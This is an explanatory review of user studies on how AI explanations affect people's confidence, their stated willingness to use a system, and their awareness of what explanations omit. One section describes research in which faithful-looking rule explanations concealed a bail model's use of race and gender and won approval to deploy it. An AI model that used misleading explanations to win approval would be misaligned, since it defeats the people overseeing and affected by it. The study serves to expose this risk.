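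People were also more confident when the AI's certainty percentage was high (5.88, averaged over the groups) than when it was low (5.63). The researchers had balanced the claims so that a high percentage didn't make a correct verdict more likely, so this difference had no basis in the AI's accuracy on those claims. People were also slightly more confident when the AI was right (5.82) than when it was wrong (5.68). That difference doesn't measure discrimination, because someone who rejects a wrong verdict has decided well and ought to be confident.

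Other studies have also found little change in confidence. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), 48 people made parole decisions alone, with an AI and with an AI that gave explanations, and their confidence did not differ reliably across the three conditions. In the nurse-scheduling study, confidence averaged 5.69 without explanations and 5.75 with them. In the 2020 study, AI advice raised confidence slightly, and adding explanations did not raise it further.

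The increases in confidence tend to come from studies in which people always worked without help first and then with it. The fraud and puzzle studies used this order, as did *The explanation makes sense* (2026), in which people classified news articles before and after seeing an AI's label and explanation. Their confidence rose from 5.29 to 5.75, while their agreement with the reference labels rose only from 47% to about 50%. Confidence rose whether or not the AI's label matched the reference. People may grow surer partly because they are considering something again, although the fake explanations in the fraud study suggest that an explanation's content also matters.

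### More confident and slower

In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) had eight professionals search sleep recordings for arousals, which are brief disruptions of sleep, with help from an AI that marked likely ones. The professionals worked both with and without explanations, in an order that differed from person to person. The explanations showed which signals had influenced the AI and how confident it was at each moment. The professionals used the AI both from the start and as a check after scoring a recording by hand.

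In the final questionnaire, participants rated their confidence while working with the AI at 7.8 out of 10 without explanations and 9.1 with them. They also found the AI's marks easier to check with explanations, and one participant wrote that the work went "much faster". The median time, however, was longer with explanations, at 36 minutes rather than 18 when the AI helped from the start, and 66 rather than 38 when it served as a check. With explanations, the participant who felt faster was about 1.5 times as fast in the first arrangement but took about twice as long in the second. Some of the extra time came from the study's instructions, which required participants to engage with the explanations, and participants sped up as they got used to the explanations.

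It is less clear whether the extra confidence was justified. Kraft and colleagues report that the experts' scores, measured relative to the AI's score alone, were about 18% higher with explanations. These were F1 scores, which combine the share of marked arousals that were real with the share of real ones that were marked. But the recordings differed between conditions, and the AI scored lower on those with explanations (0.65) than on those without (0.75). The experts averaged 0.57 with explanations and 0.55 without. The comparison is fair if the recordings that were harder for the AI were also harder for people. Otherwise, much of the 18% comes from the AI's weaker performance.

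The question about confidence also didn't separate experts' confidence in their own decisions from their confidence in the AI's marks. One expert thought the AI had marked 95% of arousals correctly, but on the full recordings, between 60% and 73% of its marks matched the reference. At one point this expert looked only at the stretches the AI had marked. If this expert gave a high rating, it probably reflected too much confidence in the AI.

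### When people should be more confident

Raising confidence is a proper goal when people are underconfident in decisions they get right. *Metacognition and metacognitive monitoring in aging* describes underconfidence as performing better than one thought. Suppose an analyst judges 90 of 100 payments correctly but is only 70% sure of each. They will needlessly escalate legitimate payments and waste a senior colleague's time. Now suppose an explanation changes none of the analyst's decisions, but raises confidence to 90% on the right ones and leaves it at 70% on the wrong ones. Average confidence becomes 88%, so underconfidence falls from 20 points to 2. Discrimination, the gap between confidence in right and wrong decisions, rises from zero to 20 points.

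The fraud study contains a likely example, though it involves the model's score rather than an explanation. The analysts escalated 5.9% of payments when they saw only the order details and 2.2% when they also saw the score, and their losses did not increase. Some of the escalations made without the score were probably unnecessary, so the added confidence saved time.

An explanation should also lower confidence when a decision is probably wrong. Steyvers and colleagues tried this by rewording the AI's explanations to begin with doubtful language when the model's internal confidence was low and firm language when it was high. People's estimates of the AI's accuracy became better calibrated, and they got better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. This method works only if the model's internal confidence is a reasonable guide to its accuracy. The people who checked claims were surer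 when the AI displayed a high percentage, even though the percentage was no guide to whether the AI was right.

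## Does saying "I would use it" show that an explanation works?

Confidence concerns a decision someone has just made, while "Would you use it?" is about future decisions, often with a system they have known for ten minutes. A fraud analyst who says yes is predicting their own behaviour and usually also recommending the tool. They may be wrong about what they will do, and they may have little idea of what the tool does.

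### A model of why people adopt software

The question "Would you use it?" comes from research on workplace software. In 1989, Fred Davis proposed the technology acceptance model to explain why employees use some systems and ignore others. The model starts with two beliefs about a system. Perceived usefulness is how far someone believes it would improve their performance at work, and perceived ease of use is how far they believe using it would take little effort. According to Chong, Blut and Zheng in *Factors Influencing the Acceptance of Healthcare Information Technologies*, both beliefs affect a person's intention to use the system, and the intention leads to use. A system that seems easy to use also tends to seem more useful.

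Later versions added other influences, such as what colleagues think and how much practical support people get. They also account for whether use is voluntary. If the retailer's managers require the fraud team to use a tool, an analyst's stated intention has little to do with whether they open it.

The model and its successors have been very popular. *Meta-Analysis of the Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology (UTAUT)* (Blut, Chong and colleagues, 2022) drew on 1,935 samples with 737,112 users for one successor alone. But these models predict uptake, and they include usefulness only as something users believe. They can therefore correctly predict that people will adopt a system that does nothing for their work.

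### From intention to use

Intentions predict behaviour to some extent. In a 1988 meta-analysis covering many kinds of behaviour, Sheppard and colleagues found an average correlation of somewhat over .5 between people's intentions and their behaviour. With a correlation of .5, about two-thirds of the analysts with above-average intentions will be above-average users, compared with half if intentions were unrelated to use. Results for software are similar. Taylor and Todd (1995) and Venkatesh and colleagues (2003) found that intention and people's sense of control over using a system together explained about 34% to 36% of the variation in use.

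The link between intention and use looks stronger when researchers don't measure use directly. In *Toward a better understanding of behavioral intention and system usage constructs*, Wu and Du (2012) found that intention correlated more weakly with actual usage than with reported or assessed usage. They conclude that intention is a poor substitute for usage. They also found that beliefs such as perceived usefulness correlate much more strongly with intention than with use. An explanation that makes a tool seem more useful will therefore probably affect people's stated intentions more than their use of the tool.

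In *Rethinking the Intention to Behavior Link in Information Technology Use*, Jeyaraj (2021) analysed 113 studies and found that intention influenced use in some but not in others. One problem is that measures of use have mixed future behaviour with current or past behaviour. An analyst who has opened a tool every day for a year will probably say they intend to keep using it. If a study counts that past year as use, the intention will match the use without having predicted it.

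A researcher testing an explanation needs to know whether raising people's intentions changes their behaviour. Webb and Sheeran (2006) point out in *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?* that most studies only correlate the two. They collected 47 experiments in which a treatment had raised people's intentions. On average, intentions rose by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour changed by 0.36, a little over half as much. The theories behind these experiments come from social and health psychology, so the ratio may differ for software.

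People who say they would use a tool, and then do, may still be unable to predict or check its outputs. The tool may also fail to improve their decisions, or treat some people unfairly. Saying "I would use it" therefore doesn't rule out poor understanding or poor results. These two problems don't always occur together, since most people benefit from many machines they couldn't explain.

### Welcome reasons, unchanged choices

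*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* compared what people said about explanations with what they did next. Twelve of the 16 participants were ward managers or their assistants, who draw up shift plans as part of their job, and the other four were nurses. The system suggested six changes to a plan, such as giving someone a day off when a shift had too many staff. Participants accepted or declined each one. They did this once with a short reason under each suggestion, such as "reduction of overstaffing", and once without reasons.

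In interviews, 11 participants described the reasons as meaningful and useful, and five said the reasons made them more willing to act on the advice. Yet participants accepted an average of 4.50 of the six suggestions with reasons and 4.44 of those without. Their questionnaire ratings of trust, user experience and explainability didn't differ reliably between the two conditions either.

Eye-tracking glasses recorded where people looked. With reasons on the screen, the median share of viewing time spent on the advice panel rose from 19% to 24%, and the share spent on the shift plan fell from 71% to 64%. The researchers suspect that the reasons reassured people, who then checked the plan less. This is plausible, but the advice panel also had more text to read, which would shift the shares even if people checked the plan just as carefully. The average time spent on the plan fell from 124 to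 104 seconds, but this difference was not statistically reliable.

The acceptance figures have limits too. People already accepted about three-quarters of the suggestions that came without reasons, and three participants never noticed the reasons. The total also doesn't show which suggestions people accepted, so it would stay the same if the reasons led someone to accept a good change and decline a bad one. The study is decent evidence that the reasons did not make people accept more suggestions, but it can't establish whether their choices improved.

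### How much accuracy would you give up?

Most studies ask for willingness on a scale from "disagree" to "agree", so participants don't have to weigh explanations against anything else. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) asked them to weigh explanations against accuracy. Participants first worked with a model that explained how it classified photographs. They then stated how accurate a hypothetical model without explanations would have to be before they would use it instead. On average, they wanted it to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate for a low-risk use such as identifying birds, 8.2 points for a supermarket checkout and 10.9 points for a self-driving car.

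These are large margins. Suppose the model with explanations is right 85% of the time. Someone who wants an extra 10.9 points before switching would keep it even if the alternative were right 95% of the time, with a third as many errors. Keeping it could be sensible if the explanations helped people catch most of the extra errors, which is close to what the main part of the study tested.

The researchers ran 19 studies with 50 people in each. They tested four kinds of explanation on photographs of birds. Grad-CAM and BagNet produce heat maps, while ProtoPNet and ProtoTree match parts of the photograph to patches of earlier photographs. In one task, people saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. In another, they saw explanations for four different predictions and picked the right one, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The researchers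 hid the names of the species so that people had to use the explanations.

| Explanation | Right predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Right prediction picked from four, when the model was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72% | 67% | 71% |
| BagNet | 76% | 58% | 46% |
| ProtoPNet | 73% | 54% | 55% |
| ProtoTree | 66% | 63% | 34% |

People did best at rejecting wrong predictions with ProtoPNet. If they behaved the same way with a model that was right 85% of the time, for every 100 predictions they would reject about 7 of the 15 wrong ones and 23 of the 85 right ones, so three-quarters of their rejections would be mistaken. With Grad-CAM, they were good at picking the right prediction out of four when the model was right, but when it was wrong their success fell to 26%, no better than guessing. People would have accepted some errors in return for these explanations, but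 the explanations gave them little help in spotting those errors.

The participants were not bird experts, and an ornithologist who could see the species names would surely catch more errors. People can also want explanations for reasons other than catching errors on the spot. Kim, Meister and colleagues mention that someone might want to examine a model's predictions in high-risk settings. After a crash, an investigator might well prefer a slightly worse system that left a record of its reasons. The amount of accuracy participants said they would give up for explanations is also hypothetical, since nobody had to work with the less accurate model or tried one without explanations.

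Participants also rated how well they understood the explanation method, on a scale where 3 meant "fair" and 4 meant "good". The average was 3.7 after the introduction, 3.8 after the task, and 3.5 after they saw their own scores. Several said they had done worse than they expected, and nobody said they had done better. In the restaurant study by Waterschoot and colleagues, attempting the questions alone lowered people's ratings, but here the ratings fell only after people saw their results. The question about accuracy came in the final part of the study, so people still valued the explanations highly after learning how little the explanations had helped them.

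### "Useful" to whom?

Perceived usefulness is a belief about one's own performance, so researchers can check it by measuring performance. Schröppel (2026) did this for reasoning traces in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, asking about Davis's two beliefs but not about intention. A language model solved mathematical word problems, and participants judged whether each solution was right and corrected it if not. One group of 43 saw ordinary step-by-step reasoning, and another group of 37 saw a redesigned version that split the reasoning into self-contained steps, each labelled with its goal, premises and result. They could click on a step to see what it depended on. If they found a mistake, they could comment on that step, and the model would redo the solution from there.

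| | Redesigned trace | Ordinary trace |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness (1–7) | 5.83 | 5.43 |
| Ease of use (1–7) | 6.09 | 5.69 |
| Trust (1–7) | 6.13 | 6.03 |
| Solutions judged correctly | 62% | 68% |
| Mistakes corrected, among people who found any | 36% | 60% |

The redesigned trace got better ratings for usefulness and ease of use but worse results on both measures of performance. The differences in performance could be due to chance, so the study does not show that the redesign did harm. The result for usefulness is also uncertain because it depends on the choice of test. Schröppel used a two-sided test for performance but a one-sided test for the ratings, which counts only a difference in the expected direction. With a two-sided test, the *p*-value for usefulness would be about .09, above the usual threshold of .05, while the result for ease of use would still be significant.

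The last row of the table leaves out people who never spotted a mistake. Each participant saw two right solutions and two wrong ones, and 24 of the 37 people with the redesigned trace missed both mistakes, compared with 19 of the 43 with the ordinary one. Part of the reason may be that the redesigned traces were about three times as long, because each step repeated the information needed to check it. This repetition makes each step easier to follow, which may be what people were rating, but it also gives them much more to read before they reach the step with the mistake.

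### Ready to deploy a biased model

In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) tried to make people approve of a model they would otherwise reject. The model predicted whether a defendant released on bail would flee or commit another crime. The researchers first asked 47 law students which of 37 facts about a defendant such a model should use or ignore. The students most wanted it to use earlier time in jail and earlier failures to appear in court, and they objected most to race and gender. The researchers then built a model from if-then rules that used race and gender and left out the two facts the students most wanted.

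They also wrote three explanations of the model, each a simpler list of rules. All three had high fidelity, meaning that the rules gave the same output as the model in 97% to 99% of cases. Rules that match a model's output can still misdescribe how it works. For example, if everyone in one postcode belonged to one ethnic group and everyone in the next belonged to another, a rule about postcodes would always give the same output as a rule about ethnicity. The researchers prove that an explanation can match a model's output perfectly in this way without mentioning the feature that people object to.

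In the experiment, 41 of the students each saw either the model's real rules or one of the explanations, then said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the student saw | Race and gender | Jail and court record | Would deploy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's real rules | Included | Left out | 9.1% |
| Explanation 1 | Left out | Left out | 70% |
| Explanation 2 | Included | Included | 10% |
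| Explanation 3 | Left out | Included | 88% |

The researchers report that the third explanation made people 9.8 times as likely to trust the model. The groups were tiny. The percentages fit 8 out of 9 students trusting the model after that explanation, compared with 1 out of 11 who saw the real rules, which gives a ratio of 9.8. A difference that large is very unlikely to be chance, but the ratio is much less certain, because one more "yes" among the 11 students would have cut it to 4.9. It is safer to say that nearly everyone rejected the model when they saw race and gender in the rules, and that most accepted it when they didn't.

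The students gave reasons that were mostly about race and gender, so they applied a sensible standard to false information. They had been told that the explanations were only correlational, but few people would conclude from this that a model might be using race even though none of its listed rules did.

It is less obvious what the students should have wanted. The third explanation is a set of rules that could itself decide bail cases, and it would give 98% of defendants the same decision as the biased model. A student who rejects one and accepts the other is judging which facts the rules mention, although the choice would change the decision for only 2% of defendants. Which facts a court uses may well matter legally, so this isn't necessarily a mistake. But it means that willingness to deploy a model is weak evidence of how the model treats people, even when the explanation is honest.

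Another six students could explore the model interactively, for instance by asking how it treated defendants of different races. Only one would have deployed it. Six people are too few to establish much, but the result fits the idea that the earlier students were misled by what they were shown.

### Why ask at all?

An explanation that nobody reads can't improve decisions. Chong and colleagues make this point about healthcare, where new systems are meant to reduce errors and paperwork but staff often don't use them. A researcher who measures only performance in a laboratory, where participants have to look at the explanation, could recommend one that busy people would switch off.

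Willingness to use an explanation matters because its average effect across a team depends on how many people use it. Suppose one display makes an analyst's decisions 4 percentage points more accurate, but only a quarter of the team would use it. The average gain is 1 point. Another display adds only 2 points, but 80% would use it, so the average gain is 1.6 points. The retailer should choose the second display, but it needs some estimate of uptake to know this. If the second display instead made decisions 2 points less accurate, wider use would increase the average loss. The retailer therefore needs a separate test of whether the effect is positive, and should expect actual uptake to differ from what the analysts said.

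Refusals can also be useful if researchers ask for the reasons. One participant in the nurse-scheduling study worried that a hospital's personnel department might use the optimised plans to justify cutting staff. Better explanations would not remove that worry, but a hospital that wants its wards to use the system would need to know about it.

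## Do people know what information they need?

A fraud analyst's rating of an explanation depends on what the analyst thinks a good explanation would contain. For example, two statements on the Explanation Satisfaction Scale are that the explanation has enough detail and that it seems complete. To respond to them, the analyst has to compare the explanation with an idea of what it should have included. If that idea leaves out something important, even an honest and careful rating will be wrong.

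An information need here means the information that would improve a person's decision or understanding, whether or not the person would ask for it. If most analysts have the same wrong idea of what they need, a survey of a thousand will be as misleading as a survey of ten. Careless answers are a different problem, because researchers can discard many of them and random errors tend to cancel out with more participants.

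### A useful note that looks worthless

Suppose an AI judges payments for the retailer. Nine in ten payments are ordinary, and the AI judges 90% of these correctly. The rest are unusual, and it judges only 40% of those correctly. For each payment, the analyst can follow the AI or check by hand. A right decision scores 1 point and a wrong one scores 0. Checking always gives the right answer but loses 0.2 points, so it scores 0.8.

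| What the analyst does | Ordinary payment | Unusual payment | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always checks | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Always follows the AI | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| Follows the AI, but checks unusual payments | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

Always following the AI yields 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.85 per payment. If the display adds a note that flags unusual payments, an analyst who checks only those gets 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.89, so the note is worth 0.04 per payment.

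An analyst who thinks the AI is 90% likely to be right about every payment has no reason to check a flagged one, because they expect 0.9 from following the AI and only 0.8 from checking. They would never act on the note, so they rate it worthless. Knowing the AI's overall accuracy wouldn't help, because an analyst who correctly puts it at 85% but assumes this holds for every payment would still expect to do better by following the AI.

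If an analyst normally follows the AI and believes it is right about a share *a* of unusual payments, the note will seem worth 0.1 × (0.8 − *a*), or nothing if *a* is 0.8 or more. An analyst who guesses 75% would value the note at 0.005, an eighth of its real value. People can also overrate a note. If an analyst wrongly thinks the AI does badly on weekend payments, when it is right about 90% of them, a weekend flag will seem valuable, but acting on it would lose 0.1 on every payment the analyst checked.

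The analyst who rates the first note worthless is right in a narrow sense, because someone who ignores the note gets 0.85 with or without it. But the retailer would be wrong to conclude that the note itself is worthless and remove it. It would do better to add that the AI is right about only 40% of unusual payments, which gives analysts a reason to check them.

### Questions people can't yet ask

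Librarians dealt with a version of this problem decades before people rated AI explanations. Taylor's *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries* (1968) describes four levels of need behind a library user's question. The visceral need is the actual need, which the person hasn't put into words. The conscious need is the person's mental description of it, and the formalized need is a proper statement of it. The compromised need is the question the person finally asks the library. A good librarian works backwards from that question by finding out, among other things, why the person wants to know and what answer they expect.

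Taylor proposed these levels as a description and did not derive them from an experiment, but they fit explanations well. An analyst who asks for "more detail on the score" might really need to know whether the model's training data included any payments like this one. A librarian could find that out with a few questions, while a five-point scale would record only the analyst's dissatisfaction with the level of detail.

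The information scientist Nicholas Belkin later described people as being in an "anomalous state of knowledge", which lecture notes from the National University of Singapore (2003) define as being unable to specify precisely what would meet their need. People who rate an explanation may not even know that something is missing, as library users do.

### Thinking you know how a zipper works

*Understanding, fast and shallow* describes a 2002 study in which Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil tested how well people notice gaps in their own knowledge. Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale of understanding from examples of shallow, partial and deep knowledge. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as zippers and can openers. They then wrote a step-by-step explanation of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's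 explanation before rating their understanding again.

People rated their understanding of a topic lower after trying to explain it. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. It was larger for mechanisms than for film plots, facts such as capital cities, or procedures such as cooking pasta.

In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) summarise several suggested causes of this illusion. People who can name the parts of a device often assume they know how it works. They overestimate how well they will remember what they have seen, and they rarely practise explaining. It is also hard to tell when an explanation of a mechanism is complete, whereas someone who can name a country's capital knows that nothing is missing. A list of reasons for a fraud score could easily produce the same illusion, because it names the factors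 without showing how they combine.

Part of the fall in ratings may have other causes. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that "How does this work?" can also mean "How do I use it?", so people may at first rate how well they can use something. Meyers and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, report that ratings also fall after people explain an unrelated phenomenon, so people may become more modest in general without having found a specific gap. The fall is good evidence that people overestimate their understanding, but it doesn't reliably show what they are missing.

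### Feeling sure about a loan model

Chromik and colleagues adapted the procedure for AI. Participants played the role of private lenders and saw a table of 16 loan requests, each with an AI's estimate of the risk of default. The AI used seven facts about the borrower, such as credit history and number of dependents. Colours showed how far each fact had raised or lowered the estimate, according to SHAP. Participants could load more requests, or invent a borrower and see the AI's estimate for them.

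Participants rated their understanding from 1 to 7. A 1 meant they could name the facts the AI used, a 4 meant they understood which facts mattered more, and a 7 meant they knew how much each value mattered and how values interacted. They then wrote 50 to 100 words about how the AI worked, answered eight questions about its predictions and saw their results, rating their understanding again after each stage. Forty people did this on a video call with a moderator, and 107 did it online on their own. The online group also gave a rating before seeing any explanations.

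| Average rating of own understanding after | With a moderator | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing predictions without explanations | – | 4.33 |
| Exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Writing about how the AI worked | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Answering eight questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

From the second row to the last, ratings fell for 63% of the people with a moderator and 72% of those online. In their first rating, after seeing a table of predictions without explanations, people in the online group on average already claimed to know which facts mattered more. By the end, they rated their understanding lower on average than they had before seeing any explanations.

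Participants with a moderator gave lower ratings after writing. The online participants wrote for about four minutes less, and their ratings barely changed until they saw their results. Answering the questions didn't lower the average rating in either group, although attempting them did lower ratings in the restaurant study. People in this study could apparently do badly on a test of their understanding without noticing.

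On average, the moderated group got 2.85 of the eight questions right and the online group 2.66, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. But the test was hard. Six questions asked people to pick the right one of five risk bands, and someone who knows which facts matter more, and so deserves a rating of 4, could easily pick the wrong band. There was also no comparison group that only rated itself several times. The fall in self-ratings may therefore exaggerate how wrong the earlier ratings were, but scores this low suggest that people didn't understand much.

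Some participants also relied on conclusions that left out a relevant fact. For instance, they remembered that self-employed people in rural areas were high risk but missed that gender mattered too. Someone who thinks the pattern is complete has no reason to ask about gender, or to rate an explanation lower for not making gender's effect clear.

### Noticing what an explanation leaves out

Chromik and colleagues measured how well people thought they understood, not whether they noticed missing information. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2024) tested that directly with 200 people, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. Participants saw four accurate explanations of models that predicted disease risk. After each one, they judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer from the explanation". One was about something the explanation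 showed, and the other was about something it left out, so the right answer to the second was "cannot infer".

One explanation was a bar chart of each medical measurement's overall importance to the model. The statement about it was that higher BMI and insulin would raise the risk, but the chart didn't show whether higher values raised or lowered it. Another explanation was a map of how one patient's prediction would change with two of the seven measurements. The statement about it was that these two were the most influential, but the map couldn't show that.

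| Explanation | Understood what it showed | Noticed what it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Map of two measurements | 85% | about 24% |
| Bar chart of importance | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| The model itself, as an equation or a tree | 50% | about 27% |

Xuan and colleagues report these percentages directly, except for the three marked "about", which follow from the coefficients of their statistical model. Guessing among three answers would be right 33% of the time, so people did worse than guessing on three of the explanations. This may partly be a test-taking habit, since people tend to assume that a question has an answer. Participants chose "cannot infer" for an average of 1.9 of their eight statements, although it was right for four. People who understood more of what the explanations showed were no better at noticing what was missing. With the bar chart, those who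 missed the omission were also more confident than those who noticed it.

Participants also rated whether each explanation was detailed enough. They gave counterfactuals the lowest ratings and noticed gaps in them most often. Although the model itself was the fullest description they saw, they also found it short on detail, presumably because they couldn't follow it. The bar chart and the map got better ratings, and most people read things into them that weren't there. Four explanations are too few to establish a pattern, and they differed in many other ways, but these ratings are what we would expect if a gap lowers a rating only when people notice it. *Helpful, Misleading or Confusing* (Small, Xuan and colleagues, 2023) calls a gap people know about a "known unknown" and one they don't know about an "unknown unknown".

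Not every gap in a person's information matters. A patient who only wants to know whether lower glucose would change the prediction doesn't need a ranking of all seven measurements. But a patient who wrongly concludes that BMI and glucose are the two most important measurements has little reason to ask about the other five. The study shows that people overlook gaps. It does not show how often this harms their decisions.

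### Urgent emails and difficult ones

People may also be wrong about which information they use. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, 50 people who handle email at work read pairs of scenarios and chose the one in each pair where they would rather have an AI draft the reply. The 16 scenarios varied in urgency, the effort of replying, the importance of the sender and whether the request was routine. Each person made 15 choices and then ranked the four factors by importance.

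Urgency came first in the rankings but had no overall effect on the choices. Its correlation with how strongly people preferred a scenario was about zero, compared with .60 for effort. People mentioned urgency in 20% of the reasons they gave while choosing, more than any other factor, and in 66% of their reflections afterwards. The researchers suggest that urgent emails are easier to remember, and that wanting help with a deadline sounds more professional than wanting to avoid effort.

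The mismatch is smaller than it sounds, because people ranked effort almost level with urgency, with average ranks of 2.18 and 2.06. Urgency may also have affected choices in ways that cancelled out. For instance, people may have wanted help with urgent routine emails but preferred to answer urgent unusual ones themselves. The average preferences point slightly this way, but the statistical evidence was inconclusive.

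The researchers also tested how well different weightings of the factors predicted people's choices. Weights based on people's rankings correctly predicted 57.7% of choices, equal weights 58.9%, and weights derived from the choices themselves 61.3%. The researchers seem to have tested this last set of weights on the same choices that produced them, which would inflate the 61.3% figure.

The choices were hypothetical, and nobody checked whether the AI's drafts would have been good. The study is therefore evidence about people's self-knowledge, not about whether their preferences were wise. People could also misjudge which parts of an explanation they use. If analysts say they value a display for the customer's history but rely on the score, a designer who expands the history will improve the wrong part.

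### Asking, offering and watching

Researchers usually study what information people need by asking them, and the answers depend on how they ask. *Identifying Explanation Needs* (Deters, Reinhardt and colleagues, 2025) describes two problems with asking people about software in general. An open question about which explanations they would like requires them to imagine situations they aren't in. If researchers offer specific explanations, people tend to accept almost any of them, whether they need them or not, because they see no drawback. Droste and colleagues, who reported this in 2023, called it the "why-not mentality". Explanations do have drawbacks, such as the extra time they took in the second fraud experiment.

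One way round this is to make people request explanations. In an earlier study, Deters and colleagues offered explanations at every point in a program and recorded which ones people requested. A request is better evidence of a need than a ticked box, but somebody has to write every explanation in advance, which is impractical for a large system.

Deters and colleagues have since looked for signs in people's behaviour that they need an explanation. They asked 66 people to recall when they had needed an explanation from software they had recently used, and what they had done at the time. More than half of the 156 behaviours people described were interruptions to their work, such as going back and forth between screens or cancelling an action. The researchers have not yet tested how reliably these signs indicate a need, and people could report only the behaviour they were aware of.

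These methods work best when people feel that something is missing. The analyst who believes the AI is 90% likely to be right about every payment wouldn't ask for the note, open it or hesitate over an unusual payment. To find a need that the analyst doesn't notice, the retailer would do better to start from the AI's record. It can use the AI's accuracy on each kind of payment, how common each kind is and the cost of a check to calculate that the note could be worth 0.04 a payment. It would still have to test whether analysts act on the note.

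### Recognising a need on sight

People who can't name their needs in advance might still recognise useful information when they see it, or find it by asking questions. Ratings might then work well enough if researchers showed people several alternatives or let them ask for more.

Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024), in *Information That Matters*, let 24 people with little knowledge of AI question an interviewer for half an hour about an AI system before they had to vote on whether to adopt it. Half considered an algorithm that predicts job-seekers' chances of finding work, and half a wristband that detects falls and monitors older people. Participants relied on their own ideas for the first 15 minutes, after which they also had a list of questions from AI developers and designers.

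The list seemed to help. Most questions about the data came only after people had seen the list, as did all seven about how reliable the predictions were. But people also asked about errors and limitations without it, and about matters it didn't cover, such as why anyone wanted to introduce the system. One job counsellor learned something that mattered to the decision by asking a follow-up question about what "regional labour market" meant in the algorithm. It also served as a stand-in for where a person lived, which the counsellor called discriminatory.

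It is less clear that the list helped people recognise what they needed. The list always came second, so some of these questions might have come up anyway. People also took many questions word for word from the list, which could again reflect the why-not mentality. Several participants said at the end that they didn't understand everything relevant but couldn't say what was missing. Schmude and colleagues call such gaps "blind spots".

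Participants' ratings of their own understanding were a poor guide to these gaps. Before receiving any explanations, only 4 of the 24 said they didn't understand the system well. One participant who gave a high rating justified it by mentioning media coverage of AI they had watched. After the questions, four people raised their ratings and six lowered them. One of the six said, "Because we talked, I realized that I don't understand it," so their lower rating was probably better informed than their first.

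*Questioning the AI* (2020), the source of the list, also reports that people naturally want to know why a system gave an answer when the answer is unexpected. One informant imagined a LIME explanation that a product wouldn't sell because it was boot cut, and wanted to know whether a skinny cut would make a difference. In this case, thinking about an explanation did reveal what it lacked. But if the AI is wrong about an unusual payment and its answer looks normal, surprise won't prompt the analyst to ask why.

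The participants in the 200-person study had an even better chance to recognise a gap, because the statement they were given named the missing information and "cannot infer" was one of the three answers. Most still answered as if the explanation contained that information. Being able to ask questions could strengthen the illusion. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, an essay, suggests that people may feel they know whatever they could easily get from a search engine or an AI.

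In *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025) doubt that it is enough to let people explore an explanation or to state its limits, partly because a full list of what it omits would be too long to read. They propose pairing explanations so that each addresses what people tend to wrongly infer from the other. For example, a list of factors might show cholesterol as the main reason for a patient's predicted risk of a heart attack, and the patient might conclude that lowering it is enough. A counterfactual could add that lower blood pressure and more exercise would together change the prediction. The idea is sensible because it doesn't rely on the patient to notice what is missing, but the researchers had not yet tested it with users.

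### Do experts know better?

Professionals often know of needs that a developer would miss. Kim and colleagues describe users of a fraud system who knew that a list of factors was not enough for them. In interviews by Schmude and colleagues, a job counsellor objected that the algorithm ignored whether a person could stay in their line of work or needed a new one. A rating from either group would be useful if it included the reasons for it.

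But researchers have reported the illusion of explanatory depth in experts too, according to *Understanding, fast and shallow*. In *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, Keil (2010) notes a view that even scientists may not differ much from laypeople in this respect. In Keil's account, science works despite this because scientists learn to draw on what other people understand. Some of the participants who questioned the interviewer tried to do the same, and one began by asking whether the interviewer would have voted for the system. Relying on others can be a sensible way to decide, but it may lead a person to give a high rating because they trust someone else's judgement.

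Technical knowledge doesn't clearly help either. Chromik and colleagues cite research by Kaur and colleagues in which data scientists and machine learning engineers took the output of explanation tools at face value and missed problems with the data or the model. In the 200-person study, people with a background in science or technology were not reliably better at noticing what explanations left out. People with more education were slightly better, by about 0.17 points out of four per level.

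An analyst with twenty years' experience can say what a decision about fraud requires, but won't know from that experience how often a new model is right about unusual payments. To judge the note's value correctly, the analyst would have to see the AI's results for ordinary and unusual payments separately.

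## Why can an empty or false explanation be rated highly?

Fraud analysts can be misled by an explanation even when they know exactly what information they need. "The system declined this payment because its risk was too high" is worded as a reason, but an analyst learns nothing from it that they couldn't learn from the score. Text that looks like an explanation but adds no useful information is called a placebic explanation. A false explanation gives wrong information about how the AI reached its output. Careful readers should be able to notice that an explanation is empty, but they often can't tell from reading one that it is false.

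### "Because I have to make copies"

The idea of placebic information comes from an experiment at a university photocopier, described in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978). A researcher approached 120 people who were about to start copying and asked to go first. Some people heard only the request. Others also heard a reason, either "because I'm in a rush" or "because I have to make copies", which is true of everyone at a photocopier.

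When the researcher had fewer pages to copy than the other person, 60% of people agreed when given no reason, 93% when given the empty reason and 94% when given the real one. When the researcher had more pages, 24% agreed whether they were given no reason or the empty one, and 42% agreed when given the real one. Langer and colleagues concluded that people respond to the form of a request out of habit unless agreeing takes some effort.

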